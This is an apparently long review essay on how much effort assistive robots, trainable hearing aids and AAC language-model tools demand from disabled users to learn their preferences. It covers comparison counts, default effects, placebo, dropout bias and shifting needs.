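Comments are only useful if the system can turn them into instructions for a robot. Shankar and colleagues gave a language model the user's comments, a description of the user's condition and equipment, a list of the task's stages, and the robot's settings with their permitted values. Taking one stage at a time, the model first sorted the information under headings from the Occupational Therapy Practice Framework, which therapists use to describe how a person's body, habits and surroundings affect daily life. It then wrote a default for each setting, any exceptions, and the reason for each. For a user who had had a stroke and disliked the robot entering their personal space, the model set a medium distance by default and a larger one whenever the robot approached the user's side.

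The model then turned these notes into a decision tree for each setting, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a value. Language models can give a different result each time, so the system repeated the whole process ten times, and a second model from another company scored the results. Each tree could earn up to five points on each of three criteria: every question tests one observable thing, yes and no lead to separate branches, and every path ends in a permitted value. With three settings, a perfect score was 45. The system kept the highest-scoring set of trees, or flagged the results for human review if no set scored 45.

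The second model checked only the form of the rules, so people had to check their content. Two experts traced all 42 preferences in the notes to the finished trees and found none missing or distorted. Three occupational therapists rated the model's reasoning, marking it down slightly for misused terms and for failing to anticipate needs that a diagnosis implied but the user had not mentioned. They also rated the final rules for safety and for how well they matched the user's wishes. Shankar and colleagues report strong approval, and that the therapists' ratings were within one point of each other on a five-point scale for 90% of the items, though this agreement does not show how safe the rules were.

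The participants approved of the rules too, and most said they would be willing to use a robot that followed them. But they judged the rules before any robot had carried them out. The researchers also didn't compare these rules with rules from the other two methods, partly because nobody had finished the comparisons. The study therefore shows that commenting was bearable and that the rules were faithful to the comments, but not whether a few more minutes of questions would have produced a better robot.

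### Was it a fair contest?

Exhaustive comparison is a weak baseline, because few designers would ask anyone to do it. Shankar and colleagues argue that systems which choose their questions still need too many answers, but they did not test such a system. The questionnaire was a more realistic alternative, and it took two minutes less than commenting. They object that somebody has to write a new questionnaire for every task and robot, which is true, but the researcher does that work, not the user. A better argument for comments is that users can mention things nobody thought to ask about.

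The choice of participants also favoured comments, since all of them could speak or type and they rated their comfort with technology at 4.4 out of 5. They watched the robot on a screen, whereas a person at home would have to teach it while it drove towards them. Shankar and colleagues cite research in which videos of simple tasks produced much the same reactions as a real robot, but that research concerned what people thought of the robot, not how tired they became.

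*PrioriTouch* (2025), a small study of a different task, also found that people preferred to use words. Its 11 participants, aged 21 to 28 and none with mobility limitations, sat in a wheelchair or lay on a bed while a robot's arm pressed against them. Ten preferred describing the contact to using controls for its strength. Describing it took less mental effort but was less precise.

### How comparisons multiply

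A set of m options contains m(m − 1)/2 pairs, because each option can be paired with m − 1 others and halving the total avoids counting any pair twice. Shankar and colleagues' 153 comparisons correspond to 18 options, since 18 × 17 / 2 = 153. Doubling the number of options roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

A user who answers consistently can skip most of the possible pairwise comparisons. They can find their favourite of m options in m − 1 comparisons by keeping the winner of each and comparing it with the next option. To rank all the options, they can build a ranked list, comparing each new option with the middle of the list, then with the middle of the half where it belongs, and so on until it has a place.

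| Options | Every pair once | Finding the favourite | Ranking them all, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 36 | 8 | 21 |
| 18 | 153 | 17 | 59 |
| 27 | 351 | 26 | 104 |
| 2,197 | 2,412,306 | 2,196 | 22,269 |

At 44 seconds per comparison, a user could find the favourite among 18 options in about 12 minutes and rank them all in about 43. Both are much faster than the two hours needed to compare every pair, but still take at least twice as long as commenting did. These faster methods also fail if the user's preferences form a cycle, which is why Shankar and colleagues chose a method that compares every pair.

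A system can reduce the number of comparisons further when an answer about one option also reveals something about others. The Widex app, for example, stops after at most 24 comparisons among 2,197 hearing-aid settings. But four answers to two-way questions can form only 16 patterns, so no system can reliably pick out one of 18 options with fewer than five answers. Five comparisons would take less than four minutes, slightly less than the questionnaire, but they would be enough only if every answer ruled out about half of the remaining options and the user never made a mistake.

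*Preferred Strength of Noise Reduction for Normally Hearing and Hearing-Impaired Listeners* (Houben, Reinten and colleagues, 2023) reports on 30 people, 20 of them with hearing loss, who compared ten strengths of noise reduction. This hearing-aid feature turns down background noise but can distort speech. Each person heard every pair in both orders and did everything twice. The 180 comparisons took about an hour and a half. Two others gave up early because they could not hear any difference.

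The participants fell into three groups, which preferred no noise reduction, a medium amount or a lot. Houben and colleagues then drew random samples from each person's answers to find how few were needed to put that person in the right group. They suggest about 15 comparisons, which would take five to ten minutes. This worked for most people who wanted none or a lot. But for five people, most of them in the middle group, the chance of a correct result never reached 50%. The researchers would give the medium setting to anyone whose answers were inconclusive. This is sensible, but some people would answer 15 questions and get a setting they could have been given at the start.

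A robot can also need fewer questions if it works out what earlier teaching left unclear. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, consider a person who shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee and carefully avoids a laptop, but pays little attention to how close the cup comes to people. The robot then asks mainly about the distance to people and explains that it is unsure about this. Twelve volunteers, aged 24 on average, answered ten such questions for each of two tasks with a simulated robot. Both the better-targeted questions and the explanations helped the robot infer the goals the researchers had given the volunteers.

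Only the explanations made the work feel lighter. Better-aimed questions didn't reduce the workload when the robot still asked ten, so a user would benefit only if it then asked fewer. Some volunteers also found it constraining to focus on one thing when they wanted to balance several. Compared with an earlier group who had taught a robot by moving its arm, the volunteers reported far less physical effort, but the difference in mental effort was too small to be conclusive. The researchers did not recruit people with disabilities, for whom even choosing between two options can be physical work.

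### Who spends the ten minutes

Even ten minutes may be too long for a clinic. Houben and colleagues think clinics rarely use comparisons because they take too long. In *Survey of Current Practice in the Fitting and Fine-Tuning*, Anderson, Arehart and Souza asked audiologists across the United States in early 2016 how they set up hearing aids for adults. Of the 248 whose answers they analysed, 58% used the manufacturer's default for noise reduction and 38% relied on their own expertise. They could not calculate a response rate because the invitation had spread through mailing lists.

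Those percentages describe only the first fitting. When audiologists adjusted noise reduction at a later visit, 96% relied on what the patient reported. So wearers do influence the setting, but usually after living with someone else's choice and returning to describe what is wrong with it. For a person with poor transport or little energy, giving feedback at a second appointment may be a much greater burden than making 15 comparisons.

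A hearing aid that learns at home would save clinic time, but the wearer would have to spend time training it. That may suit someone who likes to experiment, but it also shifts work onto disabled users, as Tang and colleagues warn.

### When a sentence takes half an hour

How long a comment takes depends mostly on how the person communicates. *Telling tales* (Waller, 2018) gives typical speeds for speech and AAC. People speak at 125 to 185 words a minute. Those who can select letters or words directly on a device manage 8 to 10, and can reach 12 to 18 with word prediction and abbreviations. People who cannot point often use scanning, in which the device highlights each row of a grid in turn until the user presses a switch, then each item in that row until they press it again. Scanning gives about 2 words a minute.

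The average comment in Shankar and colleagues' study would take about half a minute to say at 150 words a minute, 7 minutes at 10 words a minute, and more than 36 minutes at 2 words a minute. The longest comment, at 226 words, would take someone using scanning almost two hours, about as long as all 153 comparisons took at the other participants' pace. That person might well find it easier to choose between two videos with one press of a switch, and a questionnaire with a few fixed answers could be easier still.

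Shankar and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes in AAC input could carry through to the robot's rules. People who use AAC at 2 words a minute would probably also write shorter comments, which leave the language model more to guess. "Too fast" might refer to the whole task or only to the moment when the robot reached the wheelchair, and correcting a wrong guess would take several more minutes of typing.

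### Work that a count of questions leaves out

Someone has to get the equipment working before a user can answer any questions. *Ability-based Keyboards for Augmentative and Alternative Communication* reports that devices for people with severe motor disabilities often need extensive setup and maintenance by a caregiver, as well as frequent recalibration and manual changes to the interface. This burdens both the caregiver and the user. Answering even five questions a day is demanding if someone has to reposition an eye-tracker each time.

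Learning to use the equipment can take far longer than setting it up. Waller, a rehabilitation engineer who has cerebral palsy, says people may need years to master some AAC systems. In one system, users learn to produce each word with a sequence of up to three icons, from a keyboard that can have up to 144. Experts can speak impressively quickly with it, but Waller asks why people should make all the effort while the technology does little more than store words. She lists high learning demands among the reasons people abandon AAC devices, along with poor usability, difficult physical access and a shortage of professional expertise.

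Frisch, Wade and colleagues (2026), in *It's Complicated*, point out that correcting errors can take up most of a user's time. With some switch systems, a person must press several times to select a single letter, so one wrong word can mean dozens of extra presses. Eye-tracking and brain-computer interfaces require constant attention and leave few chances to rest. A robot that misunderstands one answer in ten may therefore be tolerable for someone who can correct it by speaking, but exhausting for someone who has to spell out each correction.

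Answering the same question can also take more effort at some times than at others. Frisch and colleagues note that people with ALS, a disease that progressively weakens the muscles, may have more physical ability early in the day, and that medication can change it from hour to hour. Autistic people may find communication harder when they are overstimulated. At home, a robot might therefore most need guidance when its user is least able to provide it. An average of six minutes doesn't show this variation, especially since the study's participants had presumably agreed to come on a day when they felt able to.

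Users may also have to explain what they want repeatedly, because Shankar and colleagues' system does not update its rules by itself. The therapists gave the example of a user who gets used to the robot and needs fewer announcements, but would have to ask for the change. The researchers hope to develop brief updates so that users do not have to start over, but they have not measured how much effort those would take over a year.

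### Sensing instead of asking

One option is for the system to detect signs of effort and ask for less feedback. Frisch and colleagues suggest that sensors in smart glasses could pick up electrical activity from the brain, or that software could detect when someone is making more corrections than usual. An AAC device might then offer longer predictions to a tired user, or give its own predictions less weight after a run of mistakes. They have not tried these ideas with AAC users. A person might answer slowly because they are tired, but also because they are choosing their words or talking to someone else.

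In *To Ask or Not To Ask*, Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues (2024) estimate users' effort without sensors, which they consider often invasive. Their robot picks up food for people who cannot feed themselves and can ask for help when it is unsure how to handle an item. The researchers measured the workload its questions cause by having people answer them online, sometimes while doing sums or transcribing a video. The questions ranged from multiple choice to explaining why the robot had failed. The average workload score was 0.40 for a group of 14 people with mobility limitations and three therapists simulating such limitations, compared with 0.36 for 89 people without such limitations. This difference is small compared with the variation within each group.

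A model trained on these scores predicts the workload of the next question from the type and timing of the robot's earlier questions. The robot asks only if its uncertainty about how to pick up the food is large enough to justify that workload. In a trial with 19 people, one of whom had multiple sclerosis, this robot's success rate was 26% higher than that of a robot that never asked. The change in workload was 47% smaller than with a robot that always asked.

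In simulations with a workload model based on people without limitations, the robot achieved an average task score of 0.67, close to the 0.73 it achieved by always asking. With the model based on people with limitations, it asked less and scored only 0.34, barely better than the 0.29 it achieved by never asking. Asking less was meant to reduce the work for disabled users, but it made the robot much worse at picking up their food. Many people would rather answer another question than have the robot drop their food, and an average workload score cannot be used to identify them.

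Sensors have a different drawback. *Towards softerware* (2025) argues that monitoring people's bodies and input patterns raises questions of trust, privacy and agency, even when the aim is to save them work. A system that detects a tremor to enlarge its buttons, for example, also collects information about the user's health. *Option-Driven Design* (2023) notes that some web standards deliberately hide which input devices people use, to protect the privacy of those with assistive technology. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) cites research by Hamidi and colleagues in which users of pointing tools that adapt to their movements distinguished sharply between different recipients and uses of their data. They might accept a tool that keeps the record of a tremor on their own computer but object to one that sends it to an insurer.

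### Learning from similar people

A system could instead start from what similar people preferred. Dennler and colleagues cite studies in which grouping users by their preferences made people and robots more efficient at joint assembly tasks. For hearing aids, Tasnim and colleagues describe a neural network trained on 900 clinical records, which used hearing loss, age and sex to produce settings close to the original fittings. The wearer doesn't have to answer any questions, but the network will also repeat clinicians' mistakes because it imitates past fittings.

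It is also hard to know in advance which users will have similar preferences. In Houben and colleagues' study, people with greater hearing loss tended to prefer stronger noise reduction, but the correlation was only 0.46, and each of the three groups included someone with moderate hearing loss. A system that gave strong noise reduction to everyone with moderate loss would have been wrong for those who wanted none. It is better to use other people's preferences to narrow the options, then ask each user to choose. Tasnim and colleagues describe a system for over-the-counter hearing aids that reduces a very large range of settings to a set of presets, then finds the best one for each wearer through comparisons.

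### What language models save

Language models can reduce the work of answering by expanding a few letters into a sentence. *Using large language models to accelerate communication for eye gaze typing users* reports that this substantially reduced keystrokes and increased speed for two men with ALS. Both were experienced at typing with their eyes, and the one tested in the laboratory had to practise the new method first. *Multi-System Cognitive Steering for Generative Communication* (2026) warns that such expansion can produce a sentence the user didn't mean. If the sentence is an instruction to a robot, the user must check it before the robot acts.

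A model trained on one person's own words should make fewer such mistakes. Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues (2025) tested this in *I, Robot?* on the lead author, Tobias Weinberg, who has used AAC full-time for more than ten years. For seven months he typed all his face-to-face conversation, 19,764 messages, into an app that recorded it. The team trained a language model on most of these messages, and he then used its suggestions for three months.

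He accepted suggestions in 153 of 6,564 messages, or about 2%, and most often took only one word. He averaged 41.7 words a minute with suggestions and 31.4 without, but his speed varied so much that the researchers call the improvement marginal. The suggestions helped when he was explaining his research, but he rejected all 130 when he was in a hurry at an airport. The researchers did not measure how much effort it took to read and dismiss suggestions. His case is also a poor guide to how much suggestions would help someone who types 2 words a minute. That person has far more to gain from each accepted word but may find a wrong one much harder to remove.

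Weinberg did not have to answer any questions to train the model, since he would have typed most of the messages anyway. But he began to watch what he said. Within two weeks he was avoiding swear words and dark jokes, and once he went back to his old notes app to complain about a neighbour without leaving a record. The finished model sometimes brought up his religion or family history in front of people who could see his screen. Because he types quickly for an AAC user, he could switch off the suggestions or use another app and still keep up a conversation. Someone who depends on the model to talk at a usable speed could not avoid being recorded without losing that speed.

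## Whether feedback shows what the user wants

When the wearer of a trainable hearing aid turns the volume down, the aid records the change, and after enough similar changes it starts at the lower volume. This takes almost no extra effort, because many people adjust their aids anyway. But the training helps only if people turn the control to the setting they want, and they may stop at a setting for other reasons.

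Manufacturers have sold trainable hearing aids since 2006. Walravens's doctoral thesis, *Trainable Hearing Aids in Practice* (2019), explains that some early models learned only the starting volume. If the wearer could go up or down by 8 decibels and kept choosing 2 decibels below the starting point, the aid would then start 2 decibels lower, leaving room to go up by 10 and down by 6. Later models learn separate settings for different pitches and for surroundings such as music, speech in noise or a moving car. They change gradually, so a single odd adjustment has little effect.

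### The hold of the starting point

The volume a hearing aid wearer settles on can depend heavily on where the aid starts. In *Using Trainable Hearing Aids to Examine Real-World Preferred Gain*, Mueller, Hornsby and Weber (2008) had 22 experienced wearers use trainable aids for 10 to 14 days with the volume starting 6 decibels above the prescription, and for another 10 to 14 days with it starting 6 decibels below. The settings started 12 decibels apart and were still about 9 decibels apart on average after training. Walravens gives the end points as roughly 4 decibels above the prescription and 5 below it. A system that treated either setting as the wearer's preference would mostly have learned the starting volume the audiologist had programmed.

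Most of the analysis covered only 12 of the 22 people, because the others might have reached the end of the volume range. Leaving them out probably made the starting point look more influential than it was, because anyone who reached the end had changed the volume by 8 decibels, the limit in each direction, while the remaining twelve changed it by only 1 or 2 on average. People who began with the loud setting also could not go more than 2 decibels below the prescription. Even so, the twelve in the analysis could have changed the volume further but did not.

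In questionnaires, the wearers found the loudness more appropriate and were more satisfied with it when they had started from the quieter setting, so they did care about the result. Yet when they started from the louder setting, they did not turn it down to the same level. A trainable hearing aid records only these adjustments, which did not match the wearers' ratings.

One explanation is that many settings are good enough. In *The effect of the base line response on self-adjustments* (Keidser, Dillon and Convery, 2008), 24 people with hearing loss adjusted the bass, treble and overall volume for 12 listening situations, from two different starting points. Everyone repeated the adjustments five times, each time starting from their own previous choice. According to Walravens, most made sizeable changes in the first round and hardly any afterwards, so they were not just moving towards a favourite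 in small steps. Half of the group then compared three of the resulting settings in pairs, ten times each. Of these, 83% could reliably tell the settings apart, but only 25% reliably preferred one to another. Those with a reliable preference were also less affected by the starting point.

This suggests that people stop turning the control once the sound is acceptable. They end at the loud edge of their acceptable range if they started too loud, and at the quiet edge if they started too quiet. This matters because the ratings in the Mueller trial suggest that some settings within the range are better than others.

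The starting point can even outweigh habit. In a later trial that Walravens describes, Mueller and Hornsby gave 20 people hearing aids set to a prescription about 5 to 7 decibels louder than the aids they already owned. After two weeks of training the new aids, they had turned them down a little, but not to the level they were used to. They may have found that louder was better or just put up with it.

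The pattern persists when there is no audiologist. *Over-the-counter hearing aids and integrated health-monitoring sensors*, a review, reports that the amplification of six self-fitting aids stayed stable over time, which suggests that people adjust their aids little after the first setting. *Gain Analysis of Self-Fitting Over-the-Counter Hearing Aids* finds that users generally choose less amplification than clinical targets recommend. It compares this with the "comfort fit" that clinicians sometimes give new wearers while they get used to amplified sound. If users choose less amplification for the same reason, a first setting that they never revisit reflects what was comfortable in the first week.

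### Who benefits from training

The best defence of trainable hearing aids is that they work for people who want something changed. *Real-Life efficacy and reliability of training a hearing aid* (Keidser and Alamudi, 2013) followed 26 volunteers with a median age of 79. The volunteers wore the aids with the prescribed setting for three weeks, trained them for three weeks, and then compared the trained and prescribed settings for two weeks, rating both in a diary. Eight people gave unreliable answers. Ten had changed the prescription enough for a meaningful comparison, and eight of those ten preferred their trained setting.

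Keidser and Alamudi conclude that training was mostly effective for those who wanted a change. This standard is reasonable, since a device need not improve matters for someone who is content. Other trials support their conclusion and show that people's adjustments are not arbitrary. Walravens describes a trial of a prototype by Zakis in which 13 people compared the trained and original settings in daily life, without knowing that one came from their own training. Nine of the ten who had a clear preference chose the trained setting. The review of over-the-counter aids also cites a month-long trial in which wearers used two adjustment wheels. Their overall amplification came within 1.8 decibels of an audiologist's choice, and they benefited just as much.

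It is hard to tell which users want a change. Eight of the people in the trial by Keidser and Alamudi trained their aids very little and had no preference between the two settings. They were less satisfied with the device overall, though a designer could easily take them for contented users. They may have disliked something that training could not alter, or tried a few adjustments and given up. An aid that treats an untouched control as approval would leave them dissatisfied.

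Keidser and Alamudi therefore advise clinics to ask about satisfaction as well as reading the aid's records. As Walravens summarises their advice, the clinician should restore the prescription if a wearer has changed the settings a lot and is still dissatisfied. A wearer who has changed them little can have the training switched off if satisfied, but should keep training and come back if dissatisfied. The records alone cannot distinguish these last two cases.

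The volunteers in that trial were encouraged to experiment. To see what happens in ordinary use, Walravens told 23 wearers only that the aids would try to learn from any changes they made. After two weeks, two people finished because they were hearing well and had changed nothing, and three others dropped out. Of the 18 who continued to six weeks, 11 had final settings that differed from the prescription in at least one type of environment.

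Those 11 did no better than the other seven. The two groups' average ratings of how much they could hear in situations they had chosen were 4.3 and 4.2 on a five-point scale, and a standard questionnaire showed no significant difference either. Most of the trained changes were under 2 decibels, so a large effect was unlikely. But the comparison cannot show that training was useless, because the wearers had decided for themselves whether to make changes. The 11 may have begun with less suitable settings and caught up through training. To find out, a researcher would have to switch off the learning for half of the wearers, chosen at random.

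The controls also affect what an aid can learn. Walravens had disabled the buttons on the aids, so wearers had to carry a remote control, take it out and unlock it. The thesis notes that some may have felt self-conscious about using it around other people. If a wearer leaves the remote control in a bag during dinner, that doesn't show whether they like the sound.

### How often people repeat a choice

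A hearing aid can learn a stable preference only if the wearer has one. Before the trial at home, Walravens asked 52 adults with normal to moderately impaired hearing to choose between pairs of settings in a laboratory. The settings differed in volume, the balance between bass and treble, or how strongly the microphones favoured sound from the front. The listeners heard traffic, one person talking in traffic, and two people talking in a café with either moderate or high noise. Each person judged all 19 combinations of settings and surroundings ten times. A preference counted as consistent if they chose the same setting at least nine of the ten times.

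On average, people were consistent in 11 of the 19 combinations, but individuals ranged from 3 to 17. When two settings differed by 6 decibels in volume, 48 of the 52 people had a consistent preference in traffic noise, but only 19 did in the noisier café. With a 3-decibel difference, the numbers were 47 and 14. People took about 25 seconds to decide in the noisier café, compared with 15 in traffic. Tests of hearing, memory, attention and personality did not predict who would be consistent, so a clinic has no obvious way to choose suitable people in advance. Consistency in the laboratory also did not predict who would later train an aid at home.

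Someone choosing at random would meet the nine-out-of-ten standard only about 2% of the time, so the consistent results are very unlikely to be luck. But the standard is strict. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, a person whose reward for one setting is higher by 1 picks that setting 73% of the time, and would meet the standard only about one time in five. Many of the "inconsistent" listeners may therefore have had mild preferences, which a learning system could detect with enough answers. Others may have had no preference, and a wrong estimate would do them little harm.

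Short samples of sound make the problem worse. *The effect of stimulus duration on preferences for gain adjustments* (Whitmer, Caswell-Midwinter and Naylor, 2021) reports that, in earlier work with brief sentences, people consistently judged a change in amplification as better or worse only when it was much larger than the changes clinicians usually make. A clinician or app that makes a small adjustment, presents a sentence and asks "is that better?" may get a polite guess.

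### Preferences that depend on the place

A preference that is consistent in one place can be absent in another. In *Do Adolescent Hearing Aid Users Prefer Digital Noise Reduction to Be Activated?*, Picou, Branscome and colleagues (2026) tested 15 hearing-aid wearers aged 10 to 17. In a laboratory with cafeteria noise, the participants compared hearing aids with noise reduction set to off, weak or strong, and neither they nor the experimenter knew which setting was in use. Twelve of the 15 preferred weak or strong noise reduction to none. When the participants adjusted a slider in a phone app, their choices agreed with the blind test.

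The adolescents then took the aids home for a week and were told to use the slider in noisy places and save the setting they liked. On average, the saved settings were no different from having the noise reduction off. A system would have switched it on if it had learned their preferences in the laboratory, but would probably have left it off if it had learned them at home.

Picou and colleagues give good reasons to be cautious about the home result, even though it comes from real life. Some of the places where participants listened may have been quieter than the laboratory. Many participants seldom used the app, so their saved settings may only reflect a slider they had not moved. Four could not save a setting because of technical problems or misunderstandings, and all four had preferred noise reduction in the laboratory. The researchers suggest that clinics could switch noise reduction on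 by default and let wearers change it with an app. If defaults are as hard to shift as the other trials suggest, the clinic's choice would determine the setting most wearers use.

People's preferences may also differ from what helps them. In *Hearing Aid Amplification Schemes Adjusted to Tinnitus Pitch*, 18 people with tinnitus, a ringing or buzzing with no outside source, tried three hearing-aid settings. Five had no favourite. Of the other 13, nine preferred the setting that had given them their lowest score on a tinnitus questionnaire. Random choices would have matched in about four cases, so preference was a useful guide. But for the remaining four people, a system that learned only from preference would have missed the setting that seemed to help their tinnitus most.

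### Choices that go round in a circle

One adolescent in the noise-reduction study chose each of the three settings in exactly half of the comparisons that included it. Picou and colleagues recorded this as no preference, which is probably right. But a person with definite preferences could produce the same totals, as the table shows. Each pair appears six times, so each setting is in 12 comparisons.

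| Comparison | Someone with no preference | Someone whose choices form a circle |
|---|---|---|
| Off or weak | Each chosen 3 times | Off chosen 6 times |
| Weak or strong | Each chosen 3 times | Weak chosen 6 times |
| Strong or off | Each chosen 3 times | Strong chosen 6 times |
| Total for each setting | 6 out of 12 | 6 out of 12 |

Choices that form a circle are called intransitive. They can arise when a person judges different pairs by different qualities, like the user who chose robots for speed, then distance, then quietness. Here, when two settings differ little in noise, the listener might choose the one with more natural voices, and so prefer off to weak and weak to strong. The listener might still prefer strong to off, because the difference in noise between them is large enough to decide the choice. Walravens suggests that people may change their criterion in this way, for instance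 from naturalness to ease of understanding.

Under the Bradley-Terry rule, the rewards that best fit these answers are equal, so the system predicts a 50% chance for each option in every pair, even though the listener's answer is certain. A system that keeps the winner of each comparison and tests it against the remaining option also fails, because the setting it ends up with depends on which pair it asks about first. If it begins with off and weak, off wins and then loses to strong. If it begins with weak and strong, weak wins and then loses to off. If it begins with strong and off, strong wins and then loses to weak.

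A single circle is weak evidence that someone's preferences are really circular, because slips can also produce one. Someone who answers at random will produce a circle in a quarter of all sets of three comparisons. Even someone who follows the Bradley-Terry rule perfectly, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, will do so about one time in eight. To tell a real circle from a slip, the system has to repeat each comparison, which makes more work for the user. Walravens's laboratory study repeated its pairs but never compared three settings with one another, so it could not show how common circles are. Asking the listener what decided each choice would probably explain a circle sooner than more comparisons would.

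### Preferring one of two identical fittings

People can also prefer one of two identical settings. In *Would a comprehensive hearing aid fitting process lead to placebo effects*, Wu, Dorfler and colleagues (2024) gave 30 experienced hearing aid wearers two sham fittings. One lasted 45 minutes to an hour and included several tests, measurements in the ear and fine-tuning until the person was satisfied. The other took about five minutes and used only a hearing test. After each fitting, the audiologist secretly swapped the newly adjusted aids for another pair, whose settings never changed, and the participants wore that pair for three weeks.

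At the end, 22 of the 30 participants preferred one of the two fittings, although they could choose "no preference" and the researchers had told them to judge only how the aids performed. Those 22 were fairly sure of their choice, rating their certainty at about 7 on a ten-point scale, and mostly gave the sound as their reason. One said the first fitting had sounded clearer. Fourteen favoured the elaborate fitting and eight the simple one, a split that could easily be chance, and the questionnaires showed no difference between the fittings.

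Wu and colleagues describe all 22 as affected by placebo, but the even split may also have arisen because the wearers visited more noisy restaurants in one three-week period than in the other and attributed the difference to the aids. Either way, a learning system would have received 22 confident answers even though no answer was correct.

Earlier experiments found clearer placebo effects. Wu and colleagues cite a trial in which all the hearing aids were digital, but wearers reported better results with those labelled "digital" than with those labelled "conventional". In other studies, people even recognised more speech with aids described as new. In an experiment closer to personalisation, participants helped to make the decisions in one fitting and stayed passive in the other. Both fittings used the same prescription, but 34 of the 40 participants preferred one to the other.

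Somebody who has spent weeks training an aid has a similar reason to expect an improvement. If they enjoy the result more because they took part, they really do benefit. But the system will attribute the benefit to the setting, and may then recommend that setting to people who had no part in choosing it. Trials of personalised devices should therefore conceal which setting is personalised, as Nielsen did in the hearing-aid tests with music. They could also include some pairs of identical settings, to measure how often people report a difference that is not there.

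### The people who leave

People who stop using a device also stop giving feedback. Suppose 100 people try a device. Thirty would rate it 2 out of 5, but they quit before the system collects ratings. The other 70 stay and rate it 4. The system records an average of 4.0, but the average for all 100 would be (30 × 2 + 70 × 4) / 100, or 3.4.

The error matters most when the system uses such averages to choose between designs, because a design appears better the more unhappy people it drives away. If all 100 people kept using a second design and rated it 3.6 on average, the system would still choose the first design, with its recorded 4.0, although its users were less satisfied on average and nearly a third of them had left.

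More ratings from the people who stayed would not help. If nobody knows what the 30 leavers thought, the true average could be anywhere from 3.1 (if they would all have given a 1) to 4.3 (if they would all have given a 5). The higher figure is possible because some people leave satisfied. The two people who finished the home trial by Walravens early stopped because they were hearing well. Of the three who dropped out, one was unhappy with the aids, one found them uncomfortable, and one had a partner in poor health. Picou and colleagues excluded two girls who had not worn the study aids at home. This was sensible in a study of noise reduction, but those two might have had the most to say about why someone would not wear the aids.

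Many systems start from the preferences of earlier users, and the people who stopped using them early will have contributed least to that data. An aid that learns only from its own wearer avoids this problem, but its data can have a similar gap. If someone takes their hearing aids out whenever a restaurant becomes unbearable, the aids will record plenty of adjustments in quiet rooms and almost none in restaurants. A designer could at least record when people take a device off, and ask those who stop using it for a final rating.

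### Accepting a suggested sentence

The same question arises when people who communicate with AAC use language models. When a user accepts a suggested sentence, the system can count that as evidence that the suggestion was right. But at 2 words a minute, typing an eight-word sentence takes four minutes, while accepting a suggestion may take a few seconds. Acceptance therefore shows only that the user did not think the difference between what they meant and what the model suggested was worth four minutes of typing.

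Frisch and colleagues expect AAC users to sometimes settle for "close-enough" predictions, and to accept longer ones more readily as they tire. *SocializeChat* (2025) describes a tool that builds suggestions from records of the user's own life. When a suggestion did not match reality, some participants corrected it, while others let it stand because it was socially adequate. In a log of accepted suggestions, the uncorrected ones would count as successes.

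How much people will compromise depends on the conversation. According to *One Does Not Simply 'Mm-hmm'* (2025), AAC users mostly value control over their words more than speed, but put speed first when a joke would otherwise come too late. Someone who accepts a slightly wrong punchline at dinner may therefore not accept slightly wrong wording at the doctor's. In *Why So Serious?* (2024), a study of AI help with such jokes, one participant said that the AI both matched and influenced their intentions. If the suggestion helped to form the intention, even a sincere "yes, that's what I meant" is hard to interpret.

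The errors may also tend towards the conventional. *Me, Myself, and My Voice* (2026) cites research in which AI writing assistants changed the meaning of people's text as well as its style, and moved it towards conventional views. *Recommendations for promoting user agency in the design of speech neuroprostheses* raises a similar concern about devices that decode speech from brain activity. These devices use language models to correct the decoded words, which could shift an unusual message towards a common phrase. The paper adds that designers should weigh this risk against how well the devices can currently decode speech.

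Training a model on the user's own words does not fully solve the problem. Weinberg censored himself while the app was recording, and he also removed expressions from the training data that he was not comfortable letting the model produce by itself. Weinberg and colleagues say the result was a "well-behaved" model that reflected only the "good" part of his identity. The choice was reasonable, since a person may want to make a dark joke without wanting a machine to suggest one. But the edited data recorded what he wanted the model to say, which differed from what he wanted to say himself.

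Researchers could measure the gap between accepted and intended messages, although Frisch and colleagues call this a significant challenge. In laboratory studies, participants often copy set phrases, so the researcher knows exactly what the message should be, but the participants are not expressing their own thoughts. Frisch and colleagues propose that people review their own logs and rate each assisted message for accuracy and for how much control they had over it. They would also count corrections and check whether a message achieved its purpose, for example whether a user who asked for tea got it, regardless of the wording.

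Human helpers distort messages too. In *Making my voice and owning its future*, Preece, an AAC user, recalls relying for 36 years on people to interpret his speech and gestures. He says they often changed his words, sometimes by leaving out the swearing. He later built his own AAC interface, with several pages of swear words. A suggested sentence at least appears on the screen before anyone else hears it, so the user can reject it if they have the time and energy to write another.

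## Whether a learning system can follow changing needs

A user's answers can be accurate when given but wrong a year later. In Phillips and Zhao's survey, changes in users' needs were among the best predictors of device abandonment. Unlike a cane, a device that learns could in principle adapt to such changes, but how well it does so depends on what has changed.

### Four kinds of change

A person's abilities may decline, recover or fluctuate. Some of the South Korean stroke survivors gave up their walkers because they could walk better. A sensor could detect such a recovery from a steady rise in walking speed. Fluctuations are harder to follow, because a system that treated every bad evening of someone with ALS as a lasting decline would be wrong by the next morning.

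A person's circumstances can change while the person stays the same. When the speech therapist of the nine-year-old girl in Seattle abandoned her AAC device, its records would have shown that the girl used it less, but not that the therapist had made the decision.

People's choices also change as they get used to a device. *Preset Hearing Aid Program Selection in Low-Income Communities* (Croucamp, Frisby and colleagues, 2025) followed 36 adults, with an average age of 76, in three South African communities for six months. Community health workers gave them hearing aids with four preset programmes: one for general use, one for high-pitched hearing loss, one for low-pitched loss, and one that made everything louder. The wearers tried each programme in conversation, picked one, and could change it at any time with a switch on the aid. The health workers noted which programme was on at the fitting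 and after two weeks, two months and six months.

Of the 26 people with complete records, 19 changed programme between visits at least once. (The abstract gives 80.6%, or 29 of 36, which seems to include the ten people with incomplete records as having changed.) Only four of 29 people had switched after two weeks. Of the 28 who came to both later visits, 11 switched between the fitting and two months, and 15 between two and six months. The programme for high-pitched loss was the most common at the fitting, but by six months the one for low-pitched loss was more common. Yet two audiologists who later reviewed the hearing tests would not have recommended the low-pitched programme for anyone's better ear.

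Croucamp and colleagues report that agreement with the audiologists fell from 42% to 28% for the left ear. Both figures are shares of all 36 people, but only 29 attended at six months, and agreement among those 29 was 34%. The fall was not statistically significant. The evidence that people switched programmes is stronger, and the researchers attribute the switching to adaptation and to trial and error. A system that settled on a programme after two weeks would have missed most of these switches. But nobody recorded why people switched or what they did between visits. Someone who used one programme at church and another for television could easily look like someone whose preference had changed.

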